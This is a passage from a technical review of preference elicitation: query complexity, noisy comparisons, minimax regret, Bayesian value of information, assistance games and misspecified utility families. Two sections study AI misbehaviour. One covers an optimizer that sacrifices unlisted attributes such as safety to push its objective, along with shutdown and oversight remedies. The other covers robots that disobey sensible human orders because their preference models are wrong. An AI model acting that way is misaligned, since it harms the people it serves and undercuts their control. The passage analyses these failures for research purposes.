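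Ge and colleagues deal with noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If the answers are nearly evenly split, the system concludes that the true weights lie close to the dividing line and stops searching in that direction. The number of answers needed grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are just outside the tolerance. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with six objectives and an ε of 0.05, p is only 50.6% and the expression is about 32,000. It falls to about 320 if people's choices are ten times as sensitive to differences in utility. Noisy elicitation needs so many answers because of close calls, and a search has to ask about more of them as it becomes more precise.

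### Comparisons that someone else has chosen

All these methods rely on being able to choose the questions. Developers often have to learn from comparisons they have already collected, which may reveal little about the weights. In an extreme example from Ge and colleagues, one option in every pair is better on all the objectives. Everyone with non-negative weights chooses that option, so no number of such comparisons can identify the weights.

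A system could still perfectly predict further answers to the same kind of question. In general, if answers are noise-free, the number of random comparisons needed to correctly predict the answers to all but a fraction ε of new comparisons grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. When the system chooses the questions, the number needed to find the weights themselves grows only with log(1/ε).

Noise in a person's choices can even help the system estimate w, the weight on helpfulness, provided that the system knows what kind of noise it is. Suppose one response scores two points higher on helpfulness and one point higher on harmlessness, so that its utility is higher by 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w. A person who never makes mistakes always chooses this response, whatever w is, so their choice gives no information about w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses it 82% of the time has a utility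 difference of 1.5, so w must be 0.5. This inference depends heavily on the model being right, because it infers the strength of a preference from how often people make mistakes.

### Utilities with almost no structure

A linear utility needs few questions because each answer rules out many sets of weights at once. By contrast, Zilberstein and colleagues consider arbitrary monotone utilities, which only have to never fall when one objective improves and none of the others gets worse. They prove that finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people with such utilities can take 2^Ω(d) bits of communication, which is exponential in the number of objectives, d.

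The proof uses profiles that score equally on half of the objectives and zero on the rest. There are 20 such profiles with six objectives and 184,756 with twenty. Each person has a private list of acceptable profiles. Their utility is 1 for any outcome that is at least as good as a listed profile on every objective, and 0 otherwise. All available outcomes have the same length, so none can improve on a profile on one objective without falling short on another. Therefore, only the profiles on a person's list have utility 1 for them.

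The total utility can reach 2 only if the two lists share a profile. Finding out whether two private lists overlap is a standard problem in communication theory. In the worst case, it takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries, even if the answer has to be right only two-thirds of the time. Each comparison question has three possible answers and so provides at most 1.6 bits, which means the number of questions also grows exponentially.

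This result is narrower than it may sound. With six objectives, the construction has only 20 profiles, so it says little about problems as small as the heart transplant one. It also depends on there being two people, since one person could simply name an acceptable profile in about d bits. (Comparisons alone could still be slow. Like the favourite holiday, a single acceptable profile among 184,756 could take 92,378 questions to find.)

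The theorem also concerns exact maximization in the worst case. Allowing a small error would not help in this construction, because the total is either 2 or at most 1. But accepting half of the best total makes the problem easy, since any profile on either list achieves that. The difficulty comes from utilities that jump from 0 to 1 at a few isolated points, and many real preferences are probably smoother. The theorem also does not show that a system must use linear utilities. Short lists and sums of small terms avoid the problem too, because they exclude most monotone functions.

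### Learning a policy from demonstrations

A system can also be judged by how often its policy disappoints someone, whether or not it finds their utility function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that performs a series of tasks for one person. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parking a car. The person also has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. The agent learns from demonstrations of the best policy rather than from comparisons.

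If the agent can design the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), however many situations there are. In each task, the person chooses for every situation whether to stay there or move to a reference situation with zero reward. Each choice shows whether the unknown reward for staying is above or below a threshold the agent set. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent can find all of them to within 0.01 with seven demonstrations. This is consistent with the log₂(n) limit because one demonstration covering 1,000 situations contains 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

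Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights and acts on the weights at its centre. Each such mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With six weights, this reduces the volume by at least 7%. Weights very close to the true ones are never ruled out, so the volume can't fall below a certain limit. Amin and colleagues show that the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks there are. For six weights and an ε of 0.05, that is about 440.

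They also prove that any method must make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. The agent may never discover the weights, though. If the same task keeps repeating, one demonstration is enough for the agent to perform it perfectly from then on, but the agent learns nothing about how to behave in other tasks.

The bound is much weaker if people demonstrate single runs, which involve chance, instead of complete policies. It then grows with 1/ε² rather than log(1/ε).

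### Regret after noisy comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses what a system can learn from n noisy comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Standard RLHF uses the policy that is best for the most likely weights. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which this policy has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. An action that people have rarely judged can look best by luck, and the policy then picks it.

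Their alternative is to be pessimistic. The system keeps all the weights that fit the data reasonably well, finds the lowest score that any of them give each policy, and chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. Its regret is on the order of √(d/n) if the comparisons cover the kinds of actions that the best policy would take. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

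With six features, √(d/n) is 0.05 after 2,400 comparisons and 0.025 after 9,600. Halving the regret therefore takes four times as many answers, whereas with perfect answers to well-chosen questions, halving the error takes only a few more. The constant factor in the upper bound is about 30 times larger if rewards can range from −5 to 5 than if they can only range from −1 to 1, because near-certain choices make it hard to tell how strong a preference is.

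Choosing which comparisons to collect can reduce the number needed. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies a system that learns which of several language models should answer each prompt. The system compares two models at a time and favors pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. A pair whose outcomes split 50–50 gets almost three times as many comparisons as one whose outcomes split 90–10.

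After T comparisons, the regret is on the order of √(D/T), with proven upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. D is the Natarajan dimension, which measures the size of the family of policies rather than the number of objectives. It is the largest number of prompts for which the family allows an independent choice between two models on each prompt. If a policy assigns one model to each of ten types of prompt, D is 10.

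Intuitively, the lower bound holds because each type of prompt gets about T/D comparisons on average, too few to reliably detect an advantage much smaller than √(D/T). In the worst case, the best model for each type has an advantage of about that size, so the system often picks the wrong model. With 1,000 comparisons and ten types of prompt, √(D/T) is 0.1.

This limit applies however the system selects its comparisons, so a better selection method can reduce the constant but not change the rate. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Roy and colleagues found that their selection rule led to substantially lower regret than choosing pairs uniformly when they fitted a separate model to each pair. The gain was sometimes smaller when they fitted one model to all the pairs together. The theoretical guarantee is too loose to predict these results. With five models that each win at least 10% of their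 comparisons with any other, one constant in the upper bound is about 40 million.

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Roy and colleagues don't assume that the reward is linear or that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. People's choices might form a cycle, for example, in which most prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such choices, so Roy and colleagues measure regret using the scores that fit best. Their bound therefore leaves out whatever people lose because of the misfit.

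## Choosing a plan while several candidates remain possible

A system often has to act before it has found the right utility function, because people lose patience, deadlines arrive, or some questions aren't worth the trouble of asking. It can still limit the loss by choosing a plan that does reasonably well under all the candidates that fit the answers so far. Using minimax regret, it picks the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across those candidates, without using probabilities. Using Bayesian methods, it gives each candidate a probability and picks the plan with the best average result.

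### A game against an adversary

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe minimax regret as a game. The system picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the candidate utility function under which that policy has the largest regret. If the true utility function is one of the candidates, the person's loss can't exceed that regret.

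In the earlier three-plan example, the adversary can inflict a loss of 10 on plan A or B but only 3 on plan C, so the system chooses C.

The same calculation shows which question to ask. Only someone with utility u1 prefers A to C, so asking a person to compare the two reveals whether u1 is their utility function. Asking whether C is the best of the three plans reveals whether u3 is.

| Question | Answer | Remaining candidates | Chosen plan | Worst regret |
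|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | u1, u2, u3 | C | 3 |
| Is u1 true? | Yes | u1 | A | 0 |
| Is u1 true? | No | u2, u3 | B | 2 |
| Is u3 true? | Yes | u3 | C | 0 |
| Is u3 true? | No | u1, u2 | C | 3 |

Asking about u1 lowers the worst case to 2, while asking about u3 leaves it at 3. Ruling out u3 doesn't help because the worst case comes from confusing u1 with u2.

Choosing a plan at random can lower the worst-case expected regret further. If u2 and u3 remain, the system can follow B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The expected regret is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 under u2 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 under u3. This limits only the average loss, and a person with utility u2 still loses 3 if the system picks C.

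### Computing the policy for a series of decisions

Regan and Boutilier describe each policy by its visitation frequencies, the expected number of times it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward. A set of non-negative frequencies corresponds to a policy if and only if the total for each situation equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals.

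For a finite list of reward functions, this turns minimax regret into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Let Vᵢ be the best possible value under candidate i, which ordinary planning provides. The program finds the frequencies f and the smallest number δ such that

Vᵢ − (value of f under candidate i) ≤ δ for every candidate i.

Each candidate adds one planning problem and one constraint, so a short list is easy to handle.

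This method may return a policy that chooses some actions at random. Requiring a fixed action in each situation can make the problem much harder. For example, suppose a system spends each of thirty days on either task X or task Y. Each day has a known value, which counts under u1 if the system works on X and under u2 if it works on Y. The regret under u1 is the total value of the days spent on Y, and the regret under u2 is the total value of the days spent on X. Minimizing the larger regret means splitting the thirty values into two groups with totals as equal as possible, which is an NP-hard problem. A system that tosses a coin each day splits the total value evenly on average, without any search.

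Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove a related result for candidates that may also differ in how the environment behaves. Finding the best single policy that uses neither randomness nor memory is then NP-hard, even for a finite list of candidates.

### When the family is continuous

A continuous family gives the linear program infinitely many constraints. Regan and Boutilier handle them by constraint generation, which adds constraints only as they become necessary:

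1. Find the policy with the smallest worst regret against a short list of candidates.
2. Search the whole family for the candidate that gives this policy the largest regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the one found in step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the candidate to the list and repeat.

In the three-plan example, the list might start with only u1. The system picks plan A, which has no regret under u1, but the search finds that A has a regret of 10 under u2. After adding u2 to the list, the system picks C, whose worst regret under u1 and u2 is 3. The second search finds no regret above 3 for C, so the system stops without adding u3.

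Step 1 always gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, and an exact search in step 2 gives an upper bound. The system can therefore stop early and still know how far its policy might be from the best one. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly at first.

Step 2 is the difficult part because the adversary chooses both a reward function and the best policy for it, and the value depends on the product of the two. A fixed policy's regret is highest at a corner of the family, but there may be too many corners to check. Ten situations with five actions each give 50 unknown rewards, and if each reward has its own upper and lower limit, there are 2^50 corners, about 10^15. Regan and Boutilier instead solve an optimization problem with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each situation, which is practical only for small problems. An approximate version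 is much faster, and its average error was well under 10%, but it can miss the worst candidate, so the true maximum regret may be higher than the value it calculates.

Planning backwards doesn't solve the problem either, because it would let the adversary choose a different reward function at every step. The person has only one, so this would exaggerate the possible regret.

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor (2009) that calculating minimax regret is NP-hard in general. However, the adversary only needs policies that are best for at least one candidate. Regan and Boutilier show that if the number of such policies grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a computer can find them all and calculate minimax regret in polynomial time.

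How many there are depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward function. Regan and Boutilier measured this in random problems with 64 situations:

| Numbers in the reward function | Average number of policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of situations mattered much less. When the reward depended on only two features, going from 4 to 64 situations raised the average number of policies from 3.5 to 11. This is strong evidence that a small family makes worst-case planning easier, even in a large environment. The running times are out of date, because *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) sped up the search by orders of magnitude, with a method whose running time is proportional to the number of policies.

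The adversary can be limited to a portfolio instead of the full set of policies. If, for each candidate, the portfolio contains a policy within ε of the best, this understates any policy's worst regret by at most ε. The policy with the lowest worst regret calculated this way therefore has a true worst regret at most ε above the minimum. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, give a looser bound of 2ε. They also update the portfolio during questioning. Each answer rules out some candidates, so the system can drop policies that are no longer best for any remaining candidate and replace them with better ones.

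Lutz and colleagues instead prepare a portfolio of policies in advance and choose among them once the true model is known, as a rescue team might after inspecting a disaster site. In their tests, adding a second policy always produced the largest reduction in regret, often to nearly zero. This need not hold in general, since in the three-plan example preparing A and B lowers the worst regret only from 3 to 2, and adding C lowers it to 0.

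### How quickly questions reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier tested their 2009 method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Every question was whether one reward was above the middle of its possible range. The most successful strategy for choosing questions focused on rewards that had a wide range and that either the current policy or the adversary's policy would collect often.

On average, the guaranteed regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but proving this took longer.

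A second strategy always asked about the reward with the widest range. By the end it had reduced the total width of the ranges to 15.6% of the original, compared with 67.8% for the first strategy. But regret fell more slowly, because many of its questions were about rewards that had little effect on the choice of policy.

The researchers also tested a system that divides computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the system asked about only 12% of the combinations. The simulated people in both tests always answered correctly.

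Minimax regret also did better than maximin, the rule of choosing the plan with the highest worst-case score. Maximin can choose a plan based on an unimportant difference. If plan X scores 100 under one candidate and 1 under another, while plan Y scores 2 under both, maximin picks Y because its worst score is one point higher. Minimax regret picks X because choosing Y could lose 98 points.

### Averaging the candidates

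A Bayesian system starts with a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability before the system asks any questions. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposes estimating the prior from the utility functions of similar people, such as earlier patients.

If the system can't ask questions, it only needs to average the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and plan for the result. This works because a policy's expected utility is itself a weighted average over outcomes, so the order of averaging doesn't matter. When the three candidates are equally likely, plans A and B each average 4.67 and plan C averages 6.67, so the system chooses C.

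When the candidates are ordinary reward functions, the system can average the rewards and solve one standard planning problem, however many candidates there are. Linear utilities work the same way, since the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. But in some families, the average of two members falls outside the family. For example, the average of two exponential utilities with different attitudes to risk is not exponential, so ordinary dynamic programming no longer finds the best policy.

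The Bayesian choice can differ from the minimax-regret choice. If u1 has a probability of 80% and the other two have 10% each, plan A averages 8.4 and plan C averages 6.9. The Bayesian system chooses A, which has an expected regret of 1.2 but a worst-case regret of 10. A system using minimax regret still chooses C, which has an expected regret of 2.7.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision. Suppose that the three candidates are again equally likely and the system asks whether u1 is true. A third of the time the answer is yes, and plan A scores 10. Otherwise u2 and u3 are equally likely, and plan B averages 7. The expected score after the question is

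10/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 8,

compared with 6.67 without it. The question is therefore worth 1.33, and the system should ask it if the cost in time and effort is lower than that. Asking whether u3 is true is worth nothing, because the system would choose C after either answer.

Unreliable answers reduce this value. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, the question about u1 is worth only 0.67. The system still follows A after a yes and B after a no, but some of those choices will be wrong.

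Chajewska, Koller and Parr's system repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information and updates its probability distribution over utility functions. It stops when the expected regret of its current recommendation falls below a chosen limit. It estimates that regret by drawing utility functions at random from the current distribution and finding the best policy for each.

The odds in a gamble can take any value, so there are infinitely many possible questions, but the system needs to consider only a finite number of them. If the uncertain utilities are independent, each policy's expected utility forms a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome. The researchers prove that the most valuable question about that outcome always uses odds at which two of these lines cross.

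A system that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too soon. Suppose two yes-or-no facts about a person produce four equally likely candidates. Each candidate has a specialist plan that scores 10 under it and 0 under the others, while a safe plan scores 7 under all four. After one answer, the best specialist plan averages only 5, so the system still prefers the safe plan. After both answers, it can choose a plan that scores 10. Either answer alone leaves the expected score at 7, but both together raise it by 3. If asking each question lowers the score by 1, the system should ask both.

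*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) presents a method for planning the questions and the final decision together. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem in which the system can't observe part of the situation and has to work with probabilities. Here the hidden part is the person's utility function, and the system can either ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a decision and stop. The method handles mistaken answers and sequences of questions, but it takes much more computation than one-step lookahead, so Boutilier approximates the value of each possible state of knowledge.

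### Assistance games

People also reveal what they want through their ordinary behaviour. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). The machine can learn by watching, ask a question, help before it is certain, or wait for more evidence.

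If the machine has a fixed model of how people with each goal behave, finding its best policy is again a POMDP. The machine keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each action the person takes. For example, if people with goal 1 would pick up a hammer 80% of the time and people with goal 2 only 20% of the time, seeing the person pick one up changes the odds from even to 4 to 1 in favor of goal 1.

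The planning problem grows quickly with the number of candidates, because the best action depends on the whole set of probabilities. If each probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 66 ways to divide the total among three candidates, 92,378 among ten, and about 20 million among twenty, and finer steps give even more. A planner that works backwards has to compute a value for each of these combinations in every situation. The averaging shortcut no longer works, because it ignores what the machine may learn later.

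Modelling the person is also difficult because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, how the machine should interpret an action depends on the person's entire policy. If people would start both a house and a garden wall with a row of bricks, the machine learns little from seeing someone lay one. People may also change their behaviour to make their goals clearer, in which case the person's best way to act and the machine's best way to interpret those actions depend on each other.

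### Scaling up to many possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues say that earlier studies mostly used about ten candidate goals or fewer. They built a Minecraft game in which an assistant helps someone construct a house without seeing the plan. With 1,100 grid positions and ten block types, the game allows more than 10^400 possible goals.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did poorly because most of the assistant's early guesses about where to place blocks were wrong and lost reward. The assistant therefore learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts what the person will do and which actions will earn reward, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. The network uses patterns that houses share, so the assistant doesn't need a separate probability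 for each possible house.

The researchers tested both methods with a simulated person on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate study with real people, AssistanceZero also reduced the number of actions participants needed, and they rated it almost as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

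This shows that assistance can be practical even with a huge number of candidates, if the candidates have a lot in common. However, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results are weaker evidence about unusual goals. The method also gives no upper limit on the person's loss. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when the players share a goal, and that earlier algorithms worked well in practice but were not proven to play optimally. The paper proposes learning methods for a narrower class, communication games.

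### Asking while other work continues

An AI agent can sometimes keep working after it asks a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that work for one person and are each missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records or continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the missing information. It can also send the person a question and withdraw it if a search succeeds first.

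Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. This falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three, so at some point it is better to ask than to search again.

The best time to ask depends on the agent's other work and on other agents' tasks, as well as on how uncertain the agent is. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while the work continues. The person can answer only one question at a time, so one agent's question can delay another agent's task. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal.

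The proposed rule for when to ask the person estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. It also had the lowest average cost when language model agents carried out purchasing tasks. However, the model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know the chances of a successful search.

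Wang and colleagues describe other work from 2026 on when agents should ask questions. Dong and colleagues weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. Gulati and colleagues find that the value of an answer depends on what information is missing and how far the task has progressed.

### Worst case or average

The Bayesian approach makes better use of existing information, because minimax regret ignores how likely each candidate is. A Bayesian can give a far-fetched candidate a probability of 0.1% and mostly ignore it, but under minimax regret that candidate could determine the choice of plan. A designer who uses minimax regret therefore still has to judge which candidates are plausible enough to include.

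Under minimax regret, adding a plan that the system doesn't choose can also change which plan it does choose. When only u2 and u3 remain, the system prefers B, with a worst regret of 2, to C, with a worst regret of 3. Adding a plan D that scores 0 under u2 and 9 under u3 raises B's worst regret to 5, while C's stays at 3 and D's is 10. The system switches to C, although neither B nor C has changed. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this objection and the charge that the rule is too cautious. A Bayesian system would not switch for this reason, because adding D leaves the average scores of B and C unchanged.

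Boutilier and colleagues, however, argue that good priors over utility functions are hard to build, whereas upper and lower limits are often easier to get. They add that a good average result is little help to someone for whom the decision turns out badly. Some companies using automated procurement tools wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be missing, not just a probability.

If u2 and u3 are equally likely, the Bayesian system chooses A over C when the probability of u1 is above 60%. An error in the prior matters only if it moves that probability across this threshold. If a designer is confident that the probability is at least 80%, choosing C gives up expected value to avoid an unlikely loss. That may still be sensible if a loss of 10 would be disastrous, although the utility numbers should already reflect how bad it is.

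The Bayesian approach handles mistaken answers better, because minimax regret in this form, like halving, never reconsiders a candidate it has ruled out. If someone with utility u2 mistakenly confirms u1, a minimax-regret system calculates a maximum regret of 0 for plan A and follows it, but the person loses 10. A Bayesian system that allows for mistakes can recover if later answers point to u2. Both approaches need the candidates to be on a common scale, and both can fail if the true utility function is not among them.

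A system can also use probabilities to choose questions and minimax regret to choose the plan. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, tested this on simulated bidders in auctions. They first chose each question by its worst possible answer. This rule got stuck after at most five questions, because every remaining question had at least one answer that would not have reduced the regret. The average guaranteed regret was still 0.8 on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1.

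They then treated all utility functions as equally likely and chose the question with the largest expected reduction in worst-case regret. The guaranteed regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual regret did so after five. A poor prior may lead such a system to ask more questions than necessary, but the limit on regret doesn't depend on the prior. This combination is more attractive than either rule alone when a large loss would be serious and people can answer reliably.

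## When people's real preferences lie outside the family

A regret guarantee covers only the candidate utility functions. In the example with plans A, B and C, plan C has a regret of at most 3, whichever of u1, u2 and u3 is true. But suppose the person's true utility function, t, gives A and B a value of 5 and C a value of −20, perhaps because C exposes medical records and none of the candidates accounts for privacy. A system that uses minimax regret still picks C, with a guaranteed maximum regret of 3 across the candidates, but the person's actual regret is 25.

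Asking more questions can improve the guarantee without helping the person. If the system asks whether A or B is better, this person says they are equally good. Only u3 fits that answer, so the maximum regret falls from 3 to 0, but the system still follows plan C. A Bayesian system makes the same mistake because it gave t a probability of zero at the start, and no answer can raise it.

The earlier bound of 2(η + ε) + ω still holds. The closest candidate is u3, which differs from t by 26 on plan C, so η is 26 and the bound is 52 even with perfect questioning and planning. But the system can't calculate η without knowing t.

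### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes and the person's utility rises with each of them, but limited resources prevent them from all rising together. The system's objective depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the system keeps improving that objective for as long as it can.

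If the system reaches a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could improve its objective by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

The lowest possible value may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit:

- Every extreme state is either impossible or bad for the person. Formally, the feasible states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set, so no attribute can rise or fall forever while the person stays at that level.
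- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under the first condition, optimization pushes utility below any given level if the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without this condition some incomplete objectives avoid this outcome.

For example, suppose speed and safety can add up to at most zero and the person's utility is −2^(−speed) − 2^(−safety). The system's objective includes only speed.

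| Speed | Safety | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The person benefits at first because speed was too low. The next two units of speed cancel that gain, and after that the harm roughly doubles with every step. If safety can't fall below −2, the person ends up no worse off than at the start.

Asking better questions about the listed attributes doesn't help, because the theorem applies to every continuous objective that increases with them. Better planning makes the outcome worse, and this person would have been best off if the planner had stopped at the second row.

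The result depends on diminishing returns. If utility were 2 × speed + safety, giving up safety for speed would always be worthwhile, and leaving safety out would do no harm. (Leaving speed out would still do unlimited harm, but the theorem concerns worlds in which every incomplete objective is harmful.)

The loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is milder than their theorem might suggest. A recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality ends with those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Pushing the others below zero wouldn't increase that sum, because the squares of negative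 values also count toward the limit of 100.

Omitted attributes may also improve along with the listed ones. Kim and colleagues found that portfolios built for four qualities of a response did almost as well on mixtures of nineteen. The theorem rules out such joint improvement in the long run, because it assumes that the system can always trade one attribute for another.

### Limiting the damage

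Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to make the system keep all omitted attributes at their current levels. If the objective values the listed attributes correctly at those levels, any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. But it is difficult for the system to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The system may also achieve very little. In the speed example, it cannot raise speed at all while holding safety at 2.

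The second remedy is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the system off. This gives no guarantee against a worst-case system, which could sacrifice a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in speed before the person first intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient and sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as doing so improves its objective.

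The person should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those for which a little more resource adds the most utility. Small improvements in the objective then raise true utility too. At the start of the speed example, speed is 16 times as sensitive as safety, so the person lists speed. When both reach zero, their sensitivities are equal, and the person stops the system. This works only if the system changes the world very little between checks. The person also has to know how much every attribute currently matters, including the ones left off the list.

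Combining the remedies can lead to the best possible state. The person repeatedly lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system trades one for the other while holding everything else fixed. But this requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

### When a sensible order looks like a mistake

A robot could also defer to the person's orders when its model of their preferences may be wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study when obeying is better than acting on inferred preferences. People sometimes give bad orders, so a robot that learns from past orders what someone wants can do better than one that obeys every order literally, but only if its model is accurate.

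In one set of simulations, a person with noisy judgment ordered a robot to take one of ten actions at each step. The simulations varied which features of the actions the robot knew about. A robot that also considered irrelevant features still reached the best possible performance, because it could learn to give them no weight. But if it didn't know about some of the relevant features, it could do worse than a robot that followed every order.

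The robot with missing features also disobeyed too often. For example, three routes might score −1, 0 and 1 on both price and speed, and a person might tell the robot to take the middle one because it is quiet. No weighting of price and speed makes the middle route the single best choice, so a robot that considers only those two features treats the order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. A robot that fits the most likely weights to a single order should agree with that order whenever some set of weights could justify it. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action with that order as its only evidence. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, the test improved performance when features were missing and did no harm when none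 were.

However, the test fails to detect missing features in many cases. With ten randomly generated actions and at least nine features, every action is best for some set of weights, so a robot whose model included nine of the ten relevant features would pass.

### Detecting that no candidate fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues measure how random a person's behaviour would have to be if each candidate were correct. They assume that the probability of a behaviour is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the candidate determines the cost. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a higher β means more reliable choices, and a β of zero means random ones. Many systems fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the preferences. If β is low for every candidate,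 the robot concludes that none of them explains the behaviour.

For example, the person with utility t answers that they prefer A to C and B to C. Under u1, the first answer makes sense but the second is a serious mistake. Under u2 the reverse is true, and under u3 both answers are mistakes. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting β is zero for all three candidates, so none explains the answers better than a coin toss. Neither answer alone would have revealed a problem, because u1 explains the first perfectly and u2 the second.

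Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate utility functions combined three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right candidate. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the features did not include, the robot had low confidence in every candidate.

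A missing feature can go undetected if it is related to one the robot already models. From a different starting position, some participants' movements avoided the laptop as well as their bodies, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Clumsy demonstrations can also look like evidence of a missing feature. People found it hard to demonstrate closeness to the table in the way the robot measured it, so the robot's confidence was low after a single demonstration, and it clearly identified the right candidate only after combining all 12.

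In a second study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements. A standard robot treated every push as evidence about the features in its model, while the new version learned less from pushes that those features couldn't explain. The new version's movements were significantly closer to the ideal when the pushes concerned a feature missing from the model, but there was no significant difference when they concerned a feature the model included. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new version, but did not rate it as significantly better at doing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a confusing push avoids drawing a false conclusion from it but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

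### The heart transplant study

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the real or simulated people should want. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people how they thought the US should allocate donor hearts. Each question compared two sets of results for the whole transplant system, described by six objectives such as life years gained per heart and survival on the waiting list.

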